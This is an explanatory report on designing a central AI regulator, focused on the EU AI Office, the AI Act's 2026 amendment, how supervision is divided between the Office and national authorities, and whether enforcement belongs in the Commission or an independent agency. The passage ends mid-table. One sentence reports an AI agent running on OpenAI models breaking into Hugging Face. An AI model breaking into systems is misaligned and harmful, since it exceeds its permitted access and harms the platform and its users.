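# Designing a central AI regulator for general-purpose and systemic-risk AI

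## What a central AI regulator is and the bodies involved

A central AI regulator is a public body above the national level that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models, and some of the products built on those models. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build many products on it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

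One such regulator, the AI Office, is in operation. It is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, and works under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI. The EU revised that law in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the "2026 amendment"), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to make a model's developer hand over documents, examine the model, and order the developer to fix a problem or take the model off the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as an escalating sequence. The office first asks for information, then evaluates the model if the information is insufficient, and demands measures if it finds a breach or a serious risk. A developer that does not comply risks a fine at each step.

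### National regulators, standards bodies and testing institutes

The AI Act still leaves most AI products to national regulators, whose authority ends at the border and often covers only one industry. Ireland named about 15 of them, Euronews (2025) reported. By 2 August 2025, every member state had to choose its authorities and make one of them the single point of contact. Seven months later, the Commission's public list of contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 states, according to Marcelin, who also cites researchers' worry that enforcement will be uneven across the EU.

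The case for a central body is strongest for the models themselves. A developer typically releases the same model in all 27 EU countries, so 27 separate inquiries into the same training records would mostly repeat each other. Christoph points to EU data protection law, where enforcement through 27 national authorities has been slow and inconsistent, and some of the authorities have drawn criticism for lacking resources. The drawback of centralising is that only the Commission can enforce the model rules. If the AI Office is too busy or too cautious to act against a developer, national authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce those rules themselves.

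Standards bodies write technical specifications. The European ones are CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A company that follows a European harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities start by assuming it has met its legal duties, as far as the standard covers them. Standards bodies cannot investigate or fine anyone, but their delays can hold up a law. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists late standards among the reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk AI, along with delays in establishing national authorities.

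A testing institute measures what a model can do and how it fails, and reports the result. The AI Act provides for "Union AI testing support structures", which are to carry out tests and give independent technical advice when the Commission, the member states' joint board or a national authority asks. The EU also belongs to an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, along with Japan, South Korea, the UK, the US and others. Christoph reports that the network is developing shared methods. If an institute finds that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, that finding does not by itself bind the developer, and a body with legal powers has to act on it. Testing and regulation are not fully separate in practice, since the AI Office may run its own evaluations of models or appoint outside experts to run them.

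### Two tracks: models and systems

The AI Act sets separate duties for a model and for the product built on it. For example, if a company trains a large language model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, the model is the trained network, and the chatbot is an *AI system*, the usable product with its interface, built-in instructions and filters.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a *provider* as a person or organisation that develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges money or has its headquarters in the EU. The company in the example is therefore the provider of both a model and a system.

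As provider of the model, it has four basic duties:

- It must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the authorities on request.
- It must give other companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.
- It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

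A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases its model openly, with the weights (the numbers that training produces) and certain other information available to everyone, and the model does not carry systemic risk.

The Act uses *systemic risk* to mean the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. A model is classed as posing this risk mainly on the basis of its capabilities, and its provider then has further duties. The provider must test the model against deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI among the risks.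 Just before enforcement began, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, called this a real-world example of the kind of risk the Act was meant to address.

Providers can show that they meet the model duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

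Under its own rules, the chatbot must tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and the text, images or sound it generates must carry a mark that software can detect. The Act also bans some practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has also banned systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if the provider has left out reasonable safeguards against it.

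*High-risk systems* face much heavier requirements. A system can be high-risk because of either its use or the product it is part of. The Act lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment, credit and public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, and names particular uses within each. AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device is high-risk if the law on that product requires an outside safety check. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements.

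Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on the purpose for which the provider markets it. A chatbot marketed for filtering job applications is high-risk, while the same chatbot marketed for drafting emails is not, even though the underlying model is identical. General chatbots are hard to classify this way, because a recruiter can paste CVs into one however it is marketed. The Act handles such cases through a procedure. If a national authority has good reason to think that a general-purpose system usable for a high-risk purpose breaks the rules, the authority must work with the AI Office to evaluate it.

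That recruiter is a *deployer*, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The term doesn't cover someone who asks the chatbot for a recipe at home. Deployers have duties of their own, such as labelling deepfakes.

Suppose a second company licenses the model and sells a tutoring app built on it. The second company is the provider of the app but not of the model, so it has the system duties and the developer keeps the model duties. The AI Office oversees the first company's chatbot, with some exceptions, because that company made both the model and the chatbot. The tutoring app is instead overseen by a national *market surveillance authority*, which checks products already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines.

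Splitting the duties this way makes sense because the tutoring company never saw the training data and could not document it. The split causes problems when something goes wrong and nobody knows whether the fault lies in the model or in the app. A national authority investigating a high-risk app may then lack the information that would explain the app's behaviour. It can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, so even the decentralised part of the system depends on the central regulator responding.

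### The bodies involved

The **European Commission** holds the enforcement powers over models, and the **AI Office** exercises them on its behalf. The office is legally part of the Commission, and any reference to it in the Act means the Commission.

Three bodies have advisory roles. The **AI Board** has one representative from each member state and coordinates the national authorities. The AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model, attends its meetings without a vote, and runs its secretariat. The **Scientific Panel** consists of independent experts with no ties to AI providers. The European Commission appointed 60 of them for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel answers questions and may also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model that it suspects of posing a risk across the EU. The **Advisory Forum** has members from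 industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The three standards bodies and the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats on it.

Each member state must have at least two kinds of **national authority**, a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that carry out outside conformity assessments, which are called **notified bodies** once approved. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, but the company pays for the work when the AI Office supervises the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, takes the place of the national authorities for AI that those institutions use.

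The **Court of Justice of the European Union** reviews the AI Office's decisions. In cases about AI systems, it can cancel, reduce or raise a fine, and the risk of a higher fine gives a company some reason to hesitate before appealing.

### Timeline

The AI Act applies in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* runs from August 2024 to August 2028 and includes the changes from the 2026 amendment.

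| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force; its duties start later |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on model providers apply; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over model providers; transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content apply |
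| 2 December 2026 | The ban on non-consensual intimate images applies; older systems must now mark their output too |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to high-risk systems in the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to high-risk systems in regulated products |

From August 2025 to August 2026, model providers had legal duties that nobody could enforce. Christoph notes that the AI Office could talk to them informally but could not compel them.

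The 2026 amendment took effect six days before the enforcement date. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. It gave the AI Office a larger role over AI systems but delayed the heaviest rules for them, by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The AI Office can therefore already act if the chatbot from the company in the example hides that it is a machine or engages in a banned practice. If the company sells the chatbot for screening job applicants, the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

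### The design tasks

Whoever sets up a central AI regulator has to define its remit first, because the number of models and products it covers determines the resources it needs. They then have to choose its legal form, which could be a department of an existing executive (like the AI Office), an independent agency, or a body created by treaty. The regulator also needs money and staff, and it competes with AI companies to hire people who understand frontier models.

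Once a central AI regulator exists, it has to identify which models are dangerous enough to watch closely and keep that list current as the technology changes. If its remit includes high-risk systems, somebody has to assess them before they reach the market. When the regulator suspects a breach, it needs powers to obtain information, inspect premises and test models whose makers know far more about them than it does. It then has to decide whether to order changes, accept a company's promises or impose a fine. The AI Office's first months of enforcement offer some early evidence of how such powers work in practice. Somebody must also hold the regulator to account, both when it oversteps its powers and when it fails to use them.

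## Deciding which models and systems fall under the central regulator

The AI Office supervises every general-purpose model but only some AI systems, depending on who made them or which platform they run on. In early 2026 the member states argued at length about which systems the office should supervise.

### The case for each level

The argument for supervising models centrally also partly applies to the products built on them. The AI Office can already demand a model's training records and safety tests, so it is well placed to supervise the developer's own chatbot too. The developer also deals with one supervisor for both.

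The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is often cited as a warning against leaving the regulation of large technology companies to national authorities. Under this law, a company active in several member states answers mainly to the authority in the state where it has its main EU base. This lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision. Other affected authorities then have four weeks to object, and a board of all the national authorities settles any remaining dispute. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases.

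The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into WhatsApp in December 2018 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected, the board intervened, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million. Complaints about personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram took longer. Campaigners filed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, and the Irish regulator announced its decisions in January 2023, with fines totalling €390 million.

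These cases are evidence against the lead-authority system more than against national enforcement in general. Under the GDPR, one national authority leads on a company's cases, and the company determines which one by choosing where to put its headquarters. Under the AI Act, each market surveillance authority can act on its own territory, so inconsistent decisions are a more likely problem than a single overloaded authority. A central body can also be slow. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, in December 2023 and took two years to fine it €120 million.

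The main argument for national authorities is that they already have relevant knowledge. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects governments' objections from the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. The Netherlands warned that the AI Office would sometimes lack expertise in the field concerned and could therefore burden companies needlessly. Germany did not want the office to displace established supervisors, such as those in finance. National authorities also know their own courts and procedures, which is useful because even the AI Office may need a national judge's permission for an on-site inspection.

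Austria objected on grounds of independence. Supervising police, border or court systems gives the supervisor detailed knowledge of how those institutions work, and Austria argued that no body with political functions should have that knowledge. Better staffing would not resolve this objection, because the AI Office is part of the Commission, which proposes laws and has a political leadership.

The expertise argument is strong for a bank or a hospital, whose specialist supervisor already knows it, but much weaker for a general chatbot, which no sector regulator has long experience of supervising. The final rules roughly follow this pattern, with some odd results.

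### Models: all at the centre

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive competence over general-purpose models. This covers a small developer with only the basic documentation duties as well as the maker of a model with systemic risk. (The Act also has a research exemption, which matters for models not yet on the market.)

This is the simplest part of the division because nobody has to sort models between levels. The Netherlands expected general-purpose models to become easier for smaller organisations to build, which would bring more developers, and the systems they build on their own models, under the AI Office.

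### Systems: two routes to the AI Office

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, rewrote Article 75(1) of the Act. The AI Office now has exclusive competence over a system in either of two situations. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates this competence from 2 August 2026.

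The *same-company rule* covers a system built on a general-purpose model when the same provider, or two providers in the same undertaking, developed the model and the system. In EU competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit, which can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. A lab therefore cannot take its chatbot outside the AI Office's remit by selling it through a subsidiary.

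The *platform rule* covers a system that is, or is built into, a very large online platform or search engine. "Very large" is a legal status that the Commission gives under the Digital Services Act to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The rule applies regardless of who made the underlying model.

Four groups of systems stay with national authorities even if one company made both model and system:

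- AI related to products under the safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices, lifts and toys
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as the safety of electricity or water supply
- AI provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- AI for the administration of justice

The third exception is awkwardly drafted. Article 74(6) assigns high-risk systems in financial services to national financial supervisors. If the Article 74(6) condition also applies to police and border systems, that part of the exception covers almost nothing. It is more sensible to read the condition as limiting only the financial part, and the drafting history supports this, but the wording leaves room for dispute. The exception also depends on who *provides* the system. A lab that builds a tool for police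 forces on its own model is not a law enforcement authority, so on a literal reading the AI Office supervises the lab.

None of the four exceptions applies to the platform rule. The exception for justice does not cover the election-related systems listed under the same heading in the Act, so a lab's own tool for influencing voters would come under the AI Office.

The AI Office supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the system's provider or belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If a lab uses its own chatbot to answer customers, the AI Office supervises both the chatbot's development and its use, but national authorities supervise a law firm's use of the same chatbot.

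### How the line moved during the negotiations

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendment, centralised supervision of AI systems whose model came from the same provider, except those related to Annex I products. The Commission called its amendments technical and did no impact assessment because it saw no policy options worth comparing. Sweden replied that some of the changes, as they stood by February 2026, would normally need a careful impact assessment, especially where they affected national authorities.

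The member states then extended the proposal to more companies but also added exceptions. Poland feared that companies would set up legally separate but fully dependent firms to keep their systems away from the AI Office, and asked for a test based on how companies are connected in practice. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), from February, already extended the rule to providers in the same undertaking, but excluded critical infrastructure. In March, the Council announced further exceptions for law enforcement, border management, judicial authorities and financial institutions in its *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026). Parliament's draft also covered companies in the same undertaking and added its own exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

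| | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council drafts, February and March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the model and the system | The same provider | The same provider, or providers in one undertaking | As in the Council drafts |
| Systems left to national authorities | AI related to Annex I products | Also critical infrastructure, then law enforcement, borders, courts and finance | The same areas, with conditions on some |
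| Deployers | No separate rule | Central if in the same undertaking as the provider | Central if also the provider or in the same undertaking |
| Very large platforms | Central | Central | Central |
| Deadline for answering a national authority's request | None | None in the February draft | Four months |

The Netherlands wanted national authorities to keep their powers over systems that decide on public benefits, but the final text has no exception for these systems. Austria wanted the Act's bans to stay under national enforcement because they protect fundamental rights, but the AI Office enforces the bans for every system in its remit.

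### Five examples

When a lab makes both a model and the chatbot that uses it, the AI Office supervises both. It would also supervise a version the lab markets for screening job applicants, which is high-risk, because employment is not among the four exceptions. If that version needed certification by an outside body, the AI Office would be responsible for that certification too.

**A hiring tool from another firm.** A software company licenses the lab's model and builds its own tool for screening applicants. Because the two companies are unrelated, a national market surveillance authority supervises the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model inside it. The lab's own hiring tool may do the same job for the same employers but has a different supervisor. An employer that uses either tool answers to a national authority for its own duties.

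If a very large social network adds a built-in assistant that runs on a model licensed from a lab, the assistant falls under the AI Office through the platform rule. The same-company rule does not apply because the network did not make the model. The platform rule would also apply if a small outside company had provided the assistant, and that company would then come under the AI Office because of where its customer put the product.

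Most banks would build a credit-scoring system on someone else's model, in which case neither rule applies and the national financial supervisor is in charge. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model would meet the same-company rule, but the exception for financial institutions would keep its credit scoring under the national supervisor. That bank's general customer chatbot is probably not a high-risk financial system within Article 74(6), so the AI Office would supervise it.

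The result changes again if a lab builds the credit-scoring system on its own model and sells it to the bank. Ireland asked during the negotiations who would supervise this kind of credit scoring. Under the final wording, the exception does not apply because the lab is not a financial institution. The AI Office supervises the lab as provider and the national supervisor oversees the bank as deployer, so an investigation into unfair lending could involve both.

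Suppose a lab uses its own model to build software that detects tumours in scans. The software is a medical device under one of the Annex I laws, so national authorities supervise it, even though the same company made both the model and the software. The AI Office still supervises the model. If the lab instead offers a general wellness chatbot and does not market it for diagnosis, the exception is unlikely to apply, and the AI Office would supervise the chatbot. How a company describes its product can therefore determine who supervises it.

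### Cooperation with national authorities

A national authority will often be the first to hear about a problem, because people tend to complain to an office in their own country. If the system falls under the AI Office, the authority cannot open its own case. Under Article 75(2a), it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, which must go through the state's single point of contact. The request must name the provider or deployer, describe the facts and the rules it may have broken, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion.

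The AI Office must take the request seriously and reply within four months, saying either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not. If it opens a case, it must keep the contact point informed of major developments and the outcome. The preamble to the amendment gives three examples: the opening of proceedings, a fine and the withdrawal of a system from the market.

This procedure partly answers an objection from the Netherlands, which had warned that nobody could act if the AI Office declined a case, even if a national authority suspected a breach. The office must now explain a refusal, but the national authority still cannot take over. The four-month deadline is long for a product that can change every few weeks, and it applies only to the reply, so a fix may take much longer. The procedure also depends on each state having a working contact point, and most still had none on the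 Commission's public list in March 2026.

The AI Office has no local branches, so Article 75(1b) requires national authorities to assist it, including with inspections on their territory. Sweden worried that large requests would disrupt its authorities' own work and asked for a right to refuse them under defined conditions. Existing market surveillance law gives national authorities such a right when they receive requests from one another. Article 75(1b) does not include one, though it limits national authorities' powers to what the task requires.

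Public bodies get some extra protection. Poland pointed out that supervising AI in public institutions could give the Commission access to sensitive personal data about millions of people. Under Article 75(1c), a national market surveillance authority must assist whenever the AI Office's action involves a public authority's data or AI system, though this does not by itself limit what the AI Office may look at.

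Article 75(1d) requires the AI Office to notify the authority responsible for a national market before banning or restricting a system there, or having it withdrawn or recalled. The authority can then warn of side effects, such as disruption to a hospital or school that relies on the system, but it cannot veto the decision. The AI Office must also consult national authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the Office considerable discretion.

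### The link with the Digital Services Act

The platform rule puts AI features under the Commission, which already supervises the platforms that contain them. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society and to undergo independent audits. Without the rule, a national authority could examine a social network's assistant for breaches of the AI Act while the Commission examined the same assistant as a risk on the platform.

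The preamble to the 2026 amendment makes the platform's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing such an AI system. If a video platform adds an assistant that teenagers use heavily, the platform first covers the assistant in its risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. Commission staff reviewing that assessment may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for instance on whether the assistant engages in a practice the AI Act bans. The AI Office can still open its own investigation if it suspects a breach of the AI Act.

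The two teams cannot freely share their files. According to the preamble, the Commission may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Article 75a also restricts information that the AI Office collects under its powers over systems to the purposes of the AI Act. If the platform team obtains internal tests suggesting that the assistant manipulates teenagers, and the company refuses consent, the AI Office has to request the tests again under its own powers. This stops the Commission from using one investigation to search for breaches of another law, but it also removes some of the benefit of having both teams in one institution.

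The authorities must also respect *ne bis in idem*, the principle that nobody should be punished twice for the same offence. Under the preamble, they should exchange views regularly and take account of final fines for the same conduct, so that the total stays proportionate. A platform could still be fined twice for different conduct, for example once for failing to assess its assistant's risks and once for failing to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

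Ireland, where many of the large platforms have their European base, opposed this degree of centralisation. It argued that the EU should first find out whether the division of powers under the Digital Services Act had worked. It also wanted the AI Office to act on platforms only where the authority in the company's home state had not acted on the same breach. That would have kept a national role, but it would also have brought back the most criticised feature of the GDPR, which is that the home state acts first. Germany supported putting the platforms under the AI Office.

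### Where the boundary can fail

Germany's main criticism was that the same-company rule assigns supervision by who developed the model, regardless of the system's risk. Centralising supervision of only some products can therefore create a new kind of fragmentation. If the AI Office and a national authority interpret the same requirement differently, the companies selling the two hiring tools above have to meet different standards for nearly identical products.

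A company can also change supervisors without changing its product much. Suppose a firm sells a customer-service assistant built on its own model, then switches to a cheaper model from another lab. The customers and likely harms may stay the same, but supervision passes from the AI Office to national authorities, who have to learn about the product from the beginning. Conversely, if a lab buys the independent firm behind the hiring tool, supervision of that tool moves to the AI Office. Article 75 has no rule for handing over an ongoing investigation.

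Some products would be hard to classify. An assistant might send simple questions to the company's own model and difficult ones to a licensed model. The same-company rule seems to be written for systems that use only one model, and the text does not specify how much of the work the company's own model must do for the rule to apply.

The word "undertaking" closes the loophole that Poland identified, but its scope is unclear. Czechia objected that the Act uses the same word in its rules on fines to mean a single offender. Italy warned that national authorities might interpret the word differently and come into dispute with the AI Office, and suggested that "group" might be clearer. The final version of Article 75 keeps "undertaking" and does not define it. A wholly owned subsidiary is easy to classify, but a technology company that holds a large minority stake in a lab and sells products built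 on the lab's models is harder, because somebody has to decide how much control the company has over the lab.

Some companies might prefer a national authority with few staff, while others might prefer a single AI Office to possible separate inquiries in 27 countries. Few would replace their main model just to change regulators, since the model affects cost and quality far more than the regulator does. Ordinary business decisions will probably move more products between regulators than deliberate avoidance will.

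The AI Office could also become responsible for more systems without any new decision by lawmakers, whether or not it had the staff for them. Poland expected this to happen if the market became more concentrated, because a few model developers would then also make most of the products. The Netherlands expected it to happen if model development spread to smaller organisations, because more companies would then build products on their own models.

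Germany's comments suggest a narrower rule. Germany considered central oversight important for systems from companies whose models carry systemic risk, except for AI in Annex I products, and was sceptical of going further. Such a rule would tie the regulator's remit more closely to risk and cover few companies, but it would still treat a lab's hiring tool differently from a rival's tool built on the same model. Estonia proposed centralising only cases with cross-border aspects. Most commercial chatbots are available across the EU, so this would mainly have excluded local systems from central oversight.

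Giving national authorities a backup power would address the risk of inaction more directly. If the AI Office refused a request or missed the four-month deadline, the national authority could investigate the system on its own territory. Companies would lose the certainty of a single supervisor, and two countries might reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. But a busy or cautious AI Office could no longer block enforcement across the whole EU.

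## Choosing the institution: executive department, independent agency or treaty body

The AI Office is not a separate legal entity. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the European Commission's department for digital policy. The office works under that department's annual plan and follows the Commission's internal procedures. It can investigate a developer and help prepare a formal decision, but the Commission adopts the decision. The Commission also proposes EU laws and negotiates trade agreements, including with the United States, where many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters.

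The EU could instead give enforcement to an independent agency. A third option is a worldwide body created by treaty.

### Reasons for keeping enforcement in the Commission

The Commission could act quickly. It created the office less than seven weeks after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, using staff and money it already had. A new agency takes much longer. The EU established its Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in June 2024 and expects it to need about four years to become fully operational, according to Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank. Greens/EFA's *Better Oversee Big Tech and Enforce Platforms Laws in the EU* (2022), a study from a political group in the European Parliament, accepted that Commission enforcement of the EU's platform laws might be justified in the short term, because a new institution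 would take time to set up.

Shared expertise is another advantage, because people who investigate AI models learn where the rules don't work and can tell the colleagues who draft the next version. Bruegel expects the Commission's AI proposals to get noticeably worse if that knowledge moves elsewhere. In principle, the AI Office can also coordinate easily with the teams that supervise large platforms, but *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) says they have struggled to work together on shared problems such as deepfakes.

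The arrangement also avoids a legal dispute. The EU treaties limit which powers the Commission can hand over to an agency, but those limits don't apply if the Commission keeps the powers itself.

The main objection is that the Commission is a political body. EU law often requires national regulators to be independent of both politicians and the companies they supervise. *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), points out that EU law has no equivalent protection for the Commission's own regulatory work. (CERRE's members include regulators, universities and technology companies.) The treaties make the Commission independent of national governments but politically accountable to the European Parliament. In 2022, Didier Reynders, then justice commissioner, said the Commission could not enforce data protection law as it does the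 platform laws, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to do so.

Some of the conflicts arise within the EU. In *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness*, de Streel and Meyers (2025) observe that the Commission may hesitate to act against a member state whose vote it needs for a new law. The Commission also directs much of the EU's industrial policy, so it hopes that European AI companies succeed while supervising one of them, the French developer Mistral AI. Under the 2024 decision, the AI Office must both investigate breaches and support the faster development and use of AI that contributes to the EU's competitiveness.

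### Pressure from outside

The United States has repeatedly tried to influence EU rules for its technology companies, sometimes successfully. Earlier trade disputes followed a similar pattern:

- **2012:** The Commission dropped its plan to apply EU emissions trading to flights to and from other parts of the world, after trade threats, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025).
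- **July 2021:** It suspended work on an EU-wide digital levy under US pressure.
- **2024:** It removed sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services. The US had threatened to exclude European companies from its public contracts.
- **2025:** After US tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms.
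- **August 2025:** President Trump threatened sanctions on EU officials who enforce the Digital Services Act.
- **November 2025:** The US asked for concessions on digital rules in return for relief from steel tariffs. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, called this blackmail.
- **December 2025:** The US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had signed the decision creating the AI Office.
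- **Early 2026:** Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly ordered a delay to a fine on Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. More than 30 civil society organisations protested.

Some of the pressure also comes from within the Commission. In *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Bertuzzi cites reports from 2025 that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google because he feared it would endanger a trade truce with the US.

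None of these cases involved the AI Act's rules on models, which nobody could enforce until August 2026. They also don't show that threats always work. The Commission fined X in December 2025, during the dispute, and Bertuzzi's outlet, Euronews, has reported an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs".

Bruegel concedes that no evidence so far shows that the Commission has enforced its digital laws incorrectly. That is partly because such evidence is hard to find. If the Commission never opens a case, outsiders rarely learn whether it had good grounds to open one. Outsiders will have the same difficulty judging the AI Office, since much of the relevant information about a model is available only to the developer and the regulator.

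Political influence can also make enforcement too harsh. The Commission might use its powers to hurt foreign companies in the hope of helping European ones. Bruegel sees a sign of growing protectionism in the Commission's published material on digital policy, which used the phrase "protect European" an average of four times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. I would not put much weight on this count, because the phrase could just as well refer to protecting European children or consumers.

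### Studies of independent regulators

If political pressure distorts enforcement, an independent regulator should do better. Bruegel cites several studies on this, mostly about banks and competition policy.

Three studies link lobbying or political connections to more favourable treatment by regulators. Lambert (2019) found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. Fidrmuc and colleagues (2018) found that authorities challenged or blocked a merger less often if the buyer had lobbied more before it. Mehta and colleagues (2020) found that merger reviews were relatively favourable to companies in the districts of US members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing antitrust policy.

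Other studies test independence more directly. Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. Authorities with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work, and the effect was highly significant. Larger authorities also did better. Ma (2010) found that independence improved antitrust and merger enforcement, but not where a government granted it on paper and kept some political control. Guidi (2015) found the same. In a literature survey, Koop and Jordana (2022) found that studies of utilities and finance mostly reported a positive effect or no significant effect.

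This evidence moderately supports an independent agency. The 30-country study measured reputation, which may differ from the quality of decisions, and countries that create independent authorities may also govern well in other ways. Lambert's result also weakens the case. It concerns American banks, whose federal regulators are mostly independent agencies, so independence from politicians evidently doesn't stop companies from lobbying a regulator successfully.

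Appointments are one way a regulator can end up independent in law but not in practice. Zenner and Koomen mention Ireland's choice of a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner in 2025. The law requires that office to be independent, but the government chooses who fills it.

### What EU law lets an agency decide

The legal limits on EU agencies go back to a 1958 Court of Justice judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had left outside bodies to run a scrap metal scheme, and Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a levy charged under it. The Court ruled that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervised their use, but could not delegate broad discretion that amounted to making policy.

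Under a strict reading of *Meroni*, an agency could decide whether an AI developer had published the required summary of its training data, but not how much risk of a cyberattack the public should accept.

The Court relaxed this limit in 2014. An EU law had given the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) emergency power to restrict short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The UK argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court upheld the power because the law set criteria and conditions for using it and courts could review ESMA's decisions. The ruling allows an agency to exercise some judgment within limits set by law. An AI agency could therefore probably order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, as long as the law specified what counted as dangerous and what the agency had to establish first.

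The same judgment confirmed that lawmakers can set up an agency under Article 114, the single-market provision of the EU's main treaty. The European Parliament and Council used this article for the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, and a law creating an AI agency would probably be based on it too.

A 2024 judgment on the rescue of the Spanish bank Banco Popular repeated the distinction between broad discretion and powers that are "precisely delineated". CERRE reads the judgment as support for new agencies, but a legal commentary cited by Zenner and Koomen describes it as a revival of *Meroni*. The judgment is limited evidence about what an agency may decide alone, because the banking agency's plan for Banco Popular took legal effect only once the Commission had endorsed it.

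Under these rulings, most of the AI Office's work could go to an agency. Bruegel classes information requests, tests, inspections and findings of non-compliance as technical tasks. An agency could also set fines if the law gave clear criteria for them. The tasks that are difficult to delegate are deciding which models carry systemic risk and judging whether a developer has done enough to reduce it.

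Bruegel considers the legal risk lower for the AI Act than for the DMA because the AI Act works largely like a product safety law. But it acknowledges in a note that the duties for models with systemic risk may involve discretion. Bruegel's *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), published three days before the brief, warned that moving enforcement of either law would "face legal hurdles".

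I think the legal risk is higher than the brief suggests, because a central AI regulator matters most where it has to use discretion. Checking that a document exists is easy to delegate, but deciding whether a lab's safeguards against biological misuse are good enough is harder. Lawmakers could reduce the discretion and make the powers easier to delegate by writing exact thresholds into the law, such as a score on a particular test, but those thresholds would soon go out of date, so the law would need more frequent revision.

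### Three existing models

The proposals for a digital agency mostly borrow from financial supervision, where the EU already has three working or nearly working models.

| | ESMA | AMLA | Single Supervisory Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
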